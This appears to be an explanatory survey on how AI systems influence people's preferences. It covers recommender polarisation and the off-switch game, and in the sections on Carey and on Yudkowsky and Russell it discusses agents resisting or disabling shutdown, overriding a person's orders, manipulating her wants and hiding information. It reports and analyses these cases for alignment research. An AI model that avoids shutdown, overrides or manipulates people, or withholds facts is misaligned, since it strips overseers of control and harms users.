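The system picks a qualifying policy where no other qualifying policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Each version only has to compare policies by its own reward function, so the scores don't need a common scale.

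For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but in either one would still think, as they do now, that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, even though doing so will change what Taylor wants.

Cases like Taylor's are probably uncommon. Inaction is the only policy that qualifies for Bob, Derek and Diana, so this rule would leave Diana on the sofa. The set $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, and a policy is ruled out if it is unacceptable from any one of them. A system that can change people in more ways therefore has to satisfy more versions of them, and may be able to do less.

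Three of the objectives (natural-shift, constrained and unanimous improvement) and the definition of influence also depend on what counts as inaction. An assistant can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In their recommender example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

They conclude that developers must either limit a system to help that is unambiguously good, and risk it doing nothing useful, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting some wrong. Their examples assume that the person's reward functions and the effects of each action are known, so this trade-off would remain even if the system understood people perfectly.

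Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone who will change. Societies also make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences meets every reasonable condition. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks useful assistants must wait for a theory of what is best. It is less useful to a developer who trains a system by optimisation. A teacher can influence a pupil acceptably without maximising any score, but a training process needs an objective, and all eight objectives fail in some cases when a system maximises them.

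Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how preferences develop instead of choosing which preferences to satisfy. They want limits on manipulation, and they want people's values to stay coherent, rest on good evidence, and be endorsed on reflection. They also point out that people often accept deliberate influence. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want fewer cigarettes. These standards capture more of the difference between Bob and Diana than the reward table does, because they consider how a person's preferences changed. Developers would still have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much weight to give each standard.

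### Whether a short horizon prevents influence

If influencing a person lowers reward now and raises it later, a system that counts only immediate reward has no incentive to do it. Bob is safe from influence when the system plans one or two steps ahead, but not when it plans three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies to a finite, deterministic decision process in which the person has two possible reward functions and one irreversible action leads from the first to the second.

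Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average reward per step when the system follows policy $\pi$ from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s'$ and $\theta'$ be the states immediately after the influence, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta') - \max_{\pi_n \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_n, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

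for some positive $\epsilon$, then at every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise real-time reward influence the person.

To prove this, suppose the system needs $k$ steps to bring about the change. Any reward lost during those steps has an effect on the average that shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the gain of more than $\epsilon$ per step remains. For example, preparing a person might sacrifice 1,000 units of reward in total and raise the average reward per step from 5 to only 5.1. The gain makes up for the loss after 10,000 further steps.

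The theorem doesn't show that real systems plan that far ahead. It also gives later rewards full weight, whereas many systems discount them. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, an extra 0.1 per step adds up to at most 10, however long it lasts, and would never make up for a loss of 1,000.

Clickbait shows that shorter horizons aren't always safer. Suppose a trusting reader gives an ordinary article a score of 5 and a sensational headline 8. The headline disappoints her, so at the next step she gives ordinary articles 1 and sensational headlines 0. One ordinary article restores her trust. A system with a horizon of one step shows her the headline whenever she is trusting and an article whenever she isn't, and averages 4.5. A system that looks two steps ahead and plans again at each step keeps showing her ordinary articles and averages 5, because it takes into account the lower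 scores she gives after losing trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

Lengthening the horizon could also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. A recommender that stops using clickbait because clickbait drives people away might learn to make them addicted, which takes many steps and increases its reward only later. Some influence takes so many steps that a short horizon rules it out. Developers therefore can't pick a safe horizon without knowing what kinds of influence are possible in their setting.

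It can also be unclear what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last. The prediction covers everything that follows, though each choice looks myopic because the system picks the video with the highest prediction. Suppose a viewer shown a documentary would watch for 10 minutes in total. She would watch an angry political clip for 3 minutes and whatever the system shows next for another 5, so the system predicts 8 minutes for the clip and recommends the documentary. From the few viewers who see the clip, it learns that they would have watched a second angry clip for 12 minutes, and it starts to show one next. After retraining, it predicts 15 minutes for the first clip and recommends that instead.

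Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle of deploying and retraining is a standard reinforcement learning method in which no single step plans ahead. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle reaches the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. Real recommenders may fall well short of that policy because their predictions are noisy and their audiences change.

### Incentives that training can reveal

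Krueger and colleagues tested whether supposedly myopic learners stay myopic. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could score better by behaving in a certain way but wouldn't learn to do so, even with unlimited capacity and training. Ordinary training hides many incentives for learners to change the distribution of their own inputs (auto-induced distribution shift). Developers may not know this, and may reveal these incentives by changing the training method, even if they keep the same measure of performance.

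Two "unit tests" are each simple enough that a learner will almost certainly follow an incentive if the training method reveals it. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the square of each error. Both numbers average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 therefore raises the expected loss by about 0.25 now but makes the next step easier. A learner passes if it keeps guessing 0.

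The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent 0.5 now and loses it 1 at the next step, so an agent that counts only its current reward should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation, as a recommender might do by reshaping its users.

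Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent. An agent that starts to defect scores 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, so cooperating agents, which score 0, soon overtake and replace it. Each learner still optimised only its current reward, but selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had left them in a good position.

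Longer time scales were only part of the cause. Q-learning without any such selection also failed in 10 of 30 runs, although it counted only immediate reward. The agent usually repeated its last action, so defection mostly followed defection and scored −0.5, while cooperation mostly followed cooperation and scored 0. The agent therefore credited the current action with the effect of the previous one. This happened only when the experimenters gave the agent a favourable starting point, and otherwise it always learned to defect.

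Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no agent settled on cooperation.

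It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed those interests more overall. It caused more shift than ordinary training among learners that were over 60% accurate, but less among those below 60%.

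Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the environment become less alike as their users change, so what a learner picks up in one may be wrong in the next. Context swapping needs interchangeable environments, but groups of people influenced by different recommenders are not interchangeable.

The simulation assumes that articles influence readers, so it can't show how strong that influence is in reality. It does show that changing the training procedure can increase the influence without changing what the system is supposed to maximise.

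### Simulated recommender systems

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) object that Krueger's learners differ from the reinforcement learning systems that platforms have begun to use. They simulated a recommender of political content trained with Q-learning. It consistently learned to polarise users with early recommendations so that they would click more often on later ones that matched their new opinions. The recommender's records contained only clicks, but it could learn to exploit changes in opinion because those changes affected later clicks.

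Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short and long horizons. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. The recommender gets more engagement from users with certain preferences, because those users choose less randomly. The table shows the total value of the content users chose, measured against three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

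| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got more engagement than the short-horizon one. Both shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but the long-horizon system shifted them so far that its choices would have been worthless by users' original preferences. In the last row, the training objective gives equal weight to real-time, initial and natural-shift reward. The system lost about 30% of its engagement but kept users' preferences much closer to where they had started or would have drifted anyway.

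A platform can't observe preferences, so the experiment also used a model trained to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. A recommender trained against that model with the penalty scored 15.5 on the three measures combined, compared with 3.4 without it. This is encouraging, but the simulation was deliberately built so that the recommender could gain by shifting preferences, and inferring preferences required knowing how they lead to choices. The penalty also applies to any other change in preferences, including one that a user would welcome. According to the study, nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

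### What field experiments found

In the first large field experiments, run during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to like-minded content.

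Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest one reason. Those experiments switched an algorithm off for people who had already been using it, and its effects may persist after it is switched off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

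Among those users, the ones who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

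The accounts that users followed help explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news media. People who saw its selection began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. In Carroll's terms, returning to inaction didn't restore these users' earlier state.

This is good evidence that a deployed recommender changed what people thought, at least compared with a chronological feed, but it doesn't show that the system gained from doing so. An algorithm could promote such posts simply because readers respond to them, and shift opinions as a side effect. To find an incentive like the one in the simulations, researchers would have to show that users became more engaged because their opinions had changed, and that training reinforced recommendations for that reason. The experiment found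 higher engagement among people who switched to the algorithm, but didn't separate the effect of their new opinions from the effect of a more engaging feed.

The results may not apply to other platforms or to other periods on X. Switching the whole algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on how people felt about the opposing party, but another independent experiment on X did change those feelings by using a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down within the algorithmic feed.

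## Does uncertainty about values help when the model of the person is wrong?

A value-learning agent considers many hypotheses about what Alice wants, but usually only one about how those wants lead to her behaviour. Supporters of the Bayesian approach argue that an agent unsure of her values will accept her corrections. Critics reply that this is true only if the agent's model of her is roughly right.

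### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which a robot is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose Alice's assistant can order her shopping for the week. It assigns a 60% chance to the order being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Ordering at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If the assistant waits for her approval and Alice always judges correctly, she will stop every bad order, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or not acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action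 being good and some to its being bad.

Now suppose Alice makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 - 0.4 \times e \times 10 = 6 - 10e,$$

which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that favours acting should wait only if it thinks Alice is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99% sure about the order, it would wait only for someone who erred less than 1% of the time.

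The agent has to use its own estimate of $e$, which may be wrong.

| Alice's true error rate | Rate the agent believes | What the agent does | Average true result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Waits for her | 5.5 |
| 5% | 45% | Orders at once | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | Orders at once | 2 |
| 50% | 5% | Waits for her | 1 |

In the second row, the assistant overrides a reliable person although it is as unsure about her values as before.

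Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always wait. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

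The result also assumes that the robot can learn about the action only from the person's decision. If Alice's assistant could disable the switch and then reliably find out some other way whether the order was good, it would expect 6, which is more than $6 - 10e$ for any error rate above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats it as a limit on the result, along with the accuracy of the agent's beliefs.

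### Carey's counterexamples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives numerical examples in which an agent in an assistance game (CIRL is the older name) ignores the person. The agent does so because of a programming error in the reward function, not a mistaken belief about how often the person errs, but Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

In his basic example, the person's reward parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is always worth 1. An agent with the correct formula takes her advice. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the agent uses $2 + 52\theta$. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she says and however unsure it is about $\theta$. The result is −50 in 5% of cases, and the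 average is about −1 even with the best possible advice.

An off switch alone doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects more from continuing than from stopping. If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can advise the safe action and switch off any agent that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. This works only until the agent finds a route on which nobody can reach the switch. A large reward for shutting down would make the agent shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what the agent would otherwise have received, the agent will still avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a small gain.

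Carey also considers a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The agent obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model predicted those orders. If the model failed, the agent keeps obeying. Carey imagines an agent that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order, passes the test, and then takes the bad action each time.

A researcher who advised on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a LessWrong post, replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that the theory's developers never claimed to have solved the cases Carey describes. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore asks for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior and the reward function are faulty. Carey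 thinks describing such a system within the framework is quite feasible.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, answers a similar objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expects an agent to resist being switched off, extract what information it can about people's values, and then act on a conclusion that may be badly wrong. Russell replies that an agent becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero. He adds that if the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that gives them 99.9% of the same benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without help. Yudkowsky answers that the agent doesn't have to become certain, because it stops asking once further evidence isn't worth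 the effort, and it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

Russell's reply works only if small errors in the prior cause small losses. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives a reason to doubt this, because an incomplete description of someone's preferences can lead to arbitrarily large losses. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes experiments in which a robot received repeated orders and could disobey them. When its model included everything that mattered to the person, the robot did better by using its own judgement than by always obeying. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. But when enough relevant features were missing, it could become confidently wrong and disobey the first order. He concludes that an agent should obey for a long initial period unless its designers are confident that they have identified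 what matters.

### Why behaviour can't supply the human model

An agent that tries to learn the human model along with the values needs more than observations of behaviour, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the same policy for every reward function.

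Suppose Alice picks a salad 80% of the time. She may care about health and choose wrongly one time in five, or care about taste and choose wrongly four times in five. Observing a million more meals would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not favour either explanation. In general, whatever the agent does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

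Simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation of someone's behaviour, though scientists often use it to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. If a pair $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour, so does a pair describing a person who wants the exact opposite and always plans to get what she doesn't want, and this second pair takes almost no extra information to describe. The explanation that Alice wants to do precisely what she does is also very simple. A realistic account would have to specify all her biases. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the unrealistic explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. They conjecture that realistic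 ones are more complex, and argue for this at length.

They also describe a poker player who has a strong hand and matches her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. Someone who could follow her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they already knew what each step in her brain represented. Hadfield-Menell makes the same point to Filan about a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what a person will do next. The pattern might be the person looking forward to ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that the person would love to be rid of.

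A feature missing from the assistant's model can also make a person's choice look like an error. If the model includes only price and cooking time, and Alice picks an expensive, slow dinner over a cheap, quick one, the assistant will conclude that she chose badly, when she may just prefer the taste.

Choosing between such explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Merely assuming that Alice is right more often than not would settle the salad example. Researchers have proposed several stronger ones:

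- People's errors are random, and rarer when more is at stake. This is the usual assumption, but it misreads anyone who repeats the same mistake.
- People have particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and the agent estimates how strong these are while it infers their values.
- The planner is close to this kind of noisy rationality, and the agent adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.
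- Other people's judgements about when someone is being irrational are evidence, since these often agree. They also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

Comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggest that the agent should maintain several models of the person. One commenter thinks that an irrational person causes few problems if the agent knows exactly how she errs, and that the danger comes from the agent being wrong about her errors. Several models are safer than one, but only if one of them is roughly right and the agent can get evidence that favours it.

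A small probability on the wrong hypothesis can also make manipulation attractive. Suppose the assistant can serve Alice's present wants, worth 10, or change her into someone very easy to please. It gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that her wants after the change are what count, which would make the change worth 100. If only her present wants count, her new behaviour is still worth 8. The expected value of changing her is $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 8 = 12.6$, which is more than 10, so the assistant changes her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this kind of calculation. This manipulation can occur even when learning is uninfluenceable, because the agent is exploiting a hypothesis it already holds.

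### People who are still learning what they like

Assistance games assume that the person knows her own reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a choice among several options that give rewards with unknown probabilities, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot picks that one or another, and she sees whether it gives a reward. The robot sees only her suggestions.

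If a robot assumes that a person already knows what she likes, it will tend to choose whatever she suggests most often. Suppose Alice's first plate of fish was badly cooked, so she asks for lentils. The robot treats this as her settled taste and serves lentils every night, and neither of them discovers that she would have loved fish. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck this way forever. They also prove that a robot can make sure the pair eventually settle on the best option by occasionally trying each one for her, less and less often over time, provided that she most often suggests whichever has turned out best so far.

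In the experiments, trained robots helped simulated people choose among four options for 50 rounds. Each payoff is worth 1, and always choosing the best option would earn 40 on average. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| The best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
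| Repeats an option that paid, switches if it didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might prove good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-optimal learning rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Already knows the best option, with 10% random choices | +1.46 | +1.46 |

When the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew what she liked, its help did harm in four of the five cases where she was still learning. Help could also do harm when the robot accounted for her learning but had been trained for a different learning rule, and the person in the first row lost between 0.11 and 2.20 this way. In a separate test, the researchers inferred the payoff probabilities from five of the person's choices. For three of the learning rules, assuming that she already knew what she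 liked gave a worse estimate than having seen no choices.

The person in the second row is a poor learner on her own, but each of her suggestions reveals whether the last option gave a reward. A robot with the right model of her can learn almost as much as if it had seen the rewards itself. All of these people were simulated and followed simple rules, so the figures don't measure how much harm the same mistake would do to real users.

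### Hiding information in order to help

An assistant that shares Alice's goals may still limit what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. In its first example, sharing the goal leads to openness. An assistant tries to install software, with a 50% chance of success, and can first switch on a log that shows the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without the log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so she should skip it and get 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can reward hiding them.

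They then identify three reasons why an assistant with exactly the person's goals might hide something:

- It knows something that it can't tell her. If it sees which versions of a program are compatible with her system, it may remove the others from the list she chooses from. Someone who knows that it does this learns more from the short list than from the full one.
- It wants to find out what she prefers. When she has to choose between two similar machines, it may make one look like a different type to see which type she picks. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both can send each other unlimited free messages, neither this reason nor the previous one makes hiding necessary.
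- It expects her to make mistakes. This reason can apply even when neither player has any private information.

In their example of the last reason, a person chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better, so with the summary she expects the better one to be worth 4. Suppose she picks the better setting with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in value she expects. The expected value of her choice is $4\,\sigma(4) \approx 3.93$ with the summary and $\tfrac12[\sigma(1) + 7\,\sigma(7)] \approx 3.86$ with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

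That decision depends on the assistant's model of the person. A careful reader would get 4 from either document, so hiding the manual wouldn't help her. If she also had to decide whether the better setting was worth an hour's work, she would need the exact value, which an assistant that underestimated her would have hidden. An assistant that believed Alice overreacts to salt figures might leave them out of her meal plans for her own good. She would then get the same incomplete plan as from the assistant that wanted a high rating.

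### The human model inside RLHF

RLHF makes similar assumptions about people, though developers seldom describe it that way. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an unreliable person as allowing an action of value $U$ with probability $\sigma(U/\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a choice between the action and an "off" option with a score of 0. With $\beta = 5$, the person is wrong 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. The formula allows for careless errors but not for a consistent mistake, such as Alice's trust in a meal plan that doesn't mention salt.

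Replacing the reward model with a value learner wouldn't fix this by itself. Suppose a value learner uses the same formula and starts with even odds between Alice liking plans without the figure and her not caring. The formula predicts that she would choose such plans 96% of the time if she liked them and 50% of the time if she didn't care. After she has chosen such a plan ten times in a row, the learner's odds are nearly 700 to 1 that she likes them, even though she doesn't.

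The learner could also start with a third, equally likely hypothesis that Alice dislikes salt and assumes a plan without a figure is low in it. Under this hypothesis, she would also choose the plan without the figure 96% of the time, so after ten choices the learner would still consider it about as probable as the hypothesis that she really likes such plans. The learner would then have a reason to show her the figure and see whether her choice changes. Uncertainty helps here because it covers the learner's model of Alice as well as her values.

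RLHF and assistance games differ more in what happens after such a mistake. In RLHF, developers decide what feedback to collect and when to retrain, and a new rating from Alice counts as much as an old one. In an assistance game, the agent decides how much her objection counts. The adviser on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* imagines an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she begs for chocolate, the AI should correct its belief, but it may instead conclude that she has a bias against admitting her plain tastes.

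RLHF is easier to correct mainly because developers control the training and usually reward one response at a time, not because it uses a reward model. Another commenter on the post argues that the best policies under both approaches would tend to avoid being switched off.

Developers can find some of these faults by comparing the human model's predictions with what people do. If an assistant expects Alice to object to 5% of its plans and she objects to 40%, something in its model is wrong. This test can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour, as in the salad example. In RLHF, fresh ratings expose over-optimisation. But if the raters are mistaken, their ratings rise along with the learned score, so somebody has to measure the outcome directly, such as the amount of salt. For an assistance agent, developers could record each time it overrides Alice or leaves something out,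 then give her the full facts and ask whether she agrees. They would have to collect her answers outside the agent's control, because an agent with the wrong human model could explain those away too.

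## Does repeated retraining settle on the right answer?

Developers who train reward models usually respond to distribution shift by collecting fresh judgments of what the current policy does, refitting the reward model and training again. For this to work, the cycle has to converge, and the result has to be good. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized both conditions in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

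### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a meal service shows its predicted rating beside a dish, and diners then give an average rating of 2 plus half the prediction. When it shows nothing, the average is 2. Every month the service retrains its model to predict last month's average. If the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4. At 4 the prediction is exactly right, because $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, so retraining no longer changes it. But diners now rate the dish twice as highly as they did without the model.

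If diners add 1.2 times the prediction instead of half of it, the predictions are 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7, and they keep growing. But real rating scales have a maximum. If the maximum is 10, the prediction would reach 10 in the fourth round and stay there, and it would again be perfectly accurate.

To state this generally, let $\theta$ be the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use, and $\ell(z; \theta)$ the model's loss on a piece of data $z$. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model:

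$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A performatively stable model, $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, is the best fit to the data that its use produces, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model, $\theta_{\text{PO}}$, has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data it would produce. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that developers can check stability by retraining once, but to check optimality they would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

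Retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so that each dataset has one clear best fit. The slope of the loss must change by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or the settings. And the data must shift by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the settings. Each round then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if

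$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In words, people must react weakly enough to a change in the model that each retraining changes it less than the last one did. In the meal example, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 in both cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise, as if diners liked a dish only when the model predicted they wouldn't. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable even in cases like this. If the service switches evenly between predicting 0.5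 and just under 0.5, the outcomes are 0 and 1 equally often, and no single prediction would fit them noticeably better.

### Stable, optimal and endorsed

In the meal example the stable model is also the optimal one. An example from Perdomo and colleagues separates the two. Put in terms of Alice's dinners, a model gives the probability that she will approve of a dish as $0.5 + \theta$ if it is spicy and $0.5 - \theta$ if it is mild. The true probabilities are $0.5 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$ and $0.5 - (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, where $\mu$ is her own leaning and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. The stable and optimal settings are

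$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \frac{\mu}{1 - \varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} = \frac{\mu}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. Left to herself, Alice approves of spicy dishes 70% of the time. The stable model predicts 75%, and she does approve 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and she approves 77% of the time. The optimal model's average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make Alice more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

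Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can be the worst one available. This can happen even when influence is weak enough for retraining to converge. Suppose Alice has no leaning of her own, so $\mu = 0$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. Retraining shrinks $\theta$ by 40% each round until the model predicts 50% for every dish. This model leaves Alice's tastes alone, but its error of 0.25 is the highest of any available model. A model that predicts she will always like spicy food and never mild food makes its predictions come true 80% of the time, so its error is only 0.2.

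Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model differ by at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so they are close together when influence is weak. But both definitions concern only how well a model predicts. The diners who now give a dish 4 instead of 2 may have copied the number on the screen or come to enjoy the dish. The model is stable and accurate either way, so neither property shows that diners would endorse the preference they have reached. To find out, the service would have to hide its prediction from some diners, compare their ratings with those of diners who saw it, and ask the diners who saw it whether they welcome the difference. Someone would still have to decide whether diners' earlier or later preferences count.

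### Several rounds of RLHF

In RLHF, the reward model makes the predictions, and the policy trained on it determines which answers people judge next. Retraining can therefore fail to settle even if nobody's preferences change. As before, an answer of $x$ hundred words is worth $6x - x^2$ to Alice, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. We assume that each new line has the slope of her true curve at the policy's current average length, and that each round of training starts from the original policy, whose answers average 150 words.

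With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, the first line has a slope of 3 and moves the average to 300 words. That is the best length for her, so the curve is flat there and the new line has a slope of 0. Training on the new line returns the policy to its starting point, with an average of 150 words. The next ratings give a slope of 3 again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each round multiplies the difference between the average and the stable length by −0.5 divided by the penalty weight. The average therefore converges to 200 words with a weight of 1, but swings more widely each round with a weight of 0.25.

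Keeping the old ratings stops the cycle. After two rounds, the pooled data give an average slope of 1.5, which moves the policy to 225 words. The true slope at that length is also 1.5, so further rounds don't change the policy, though its answers are still shorter than Alice would like.
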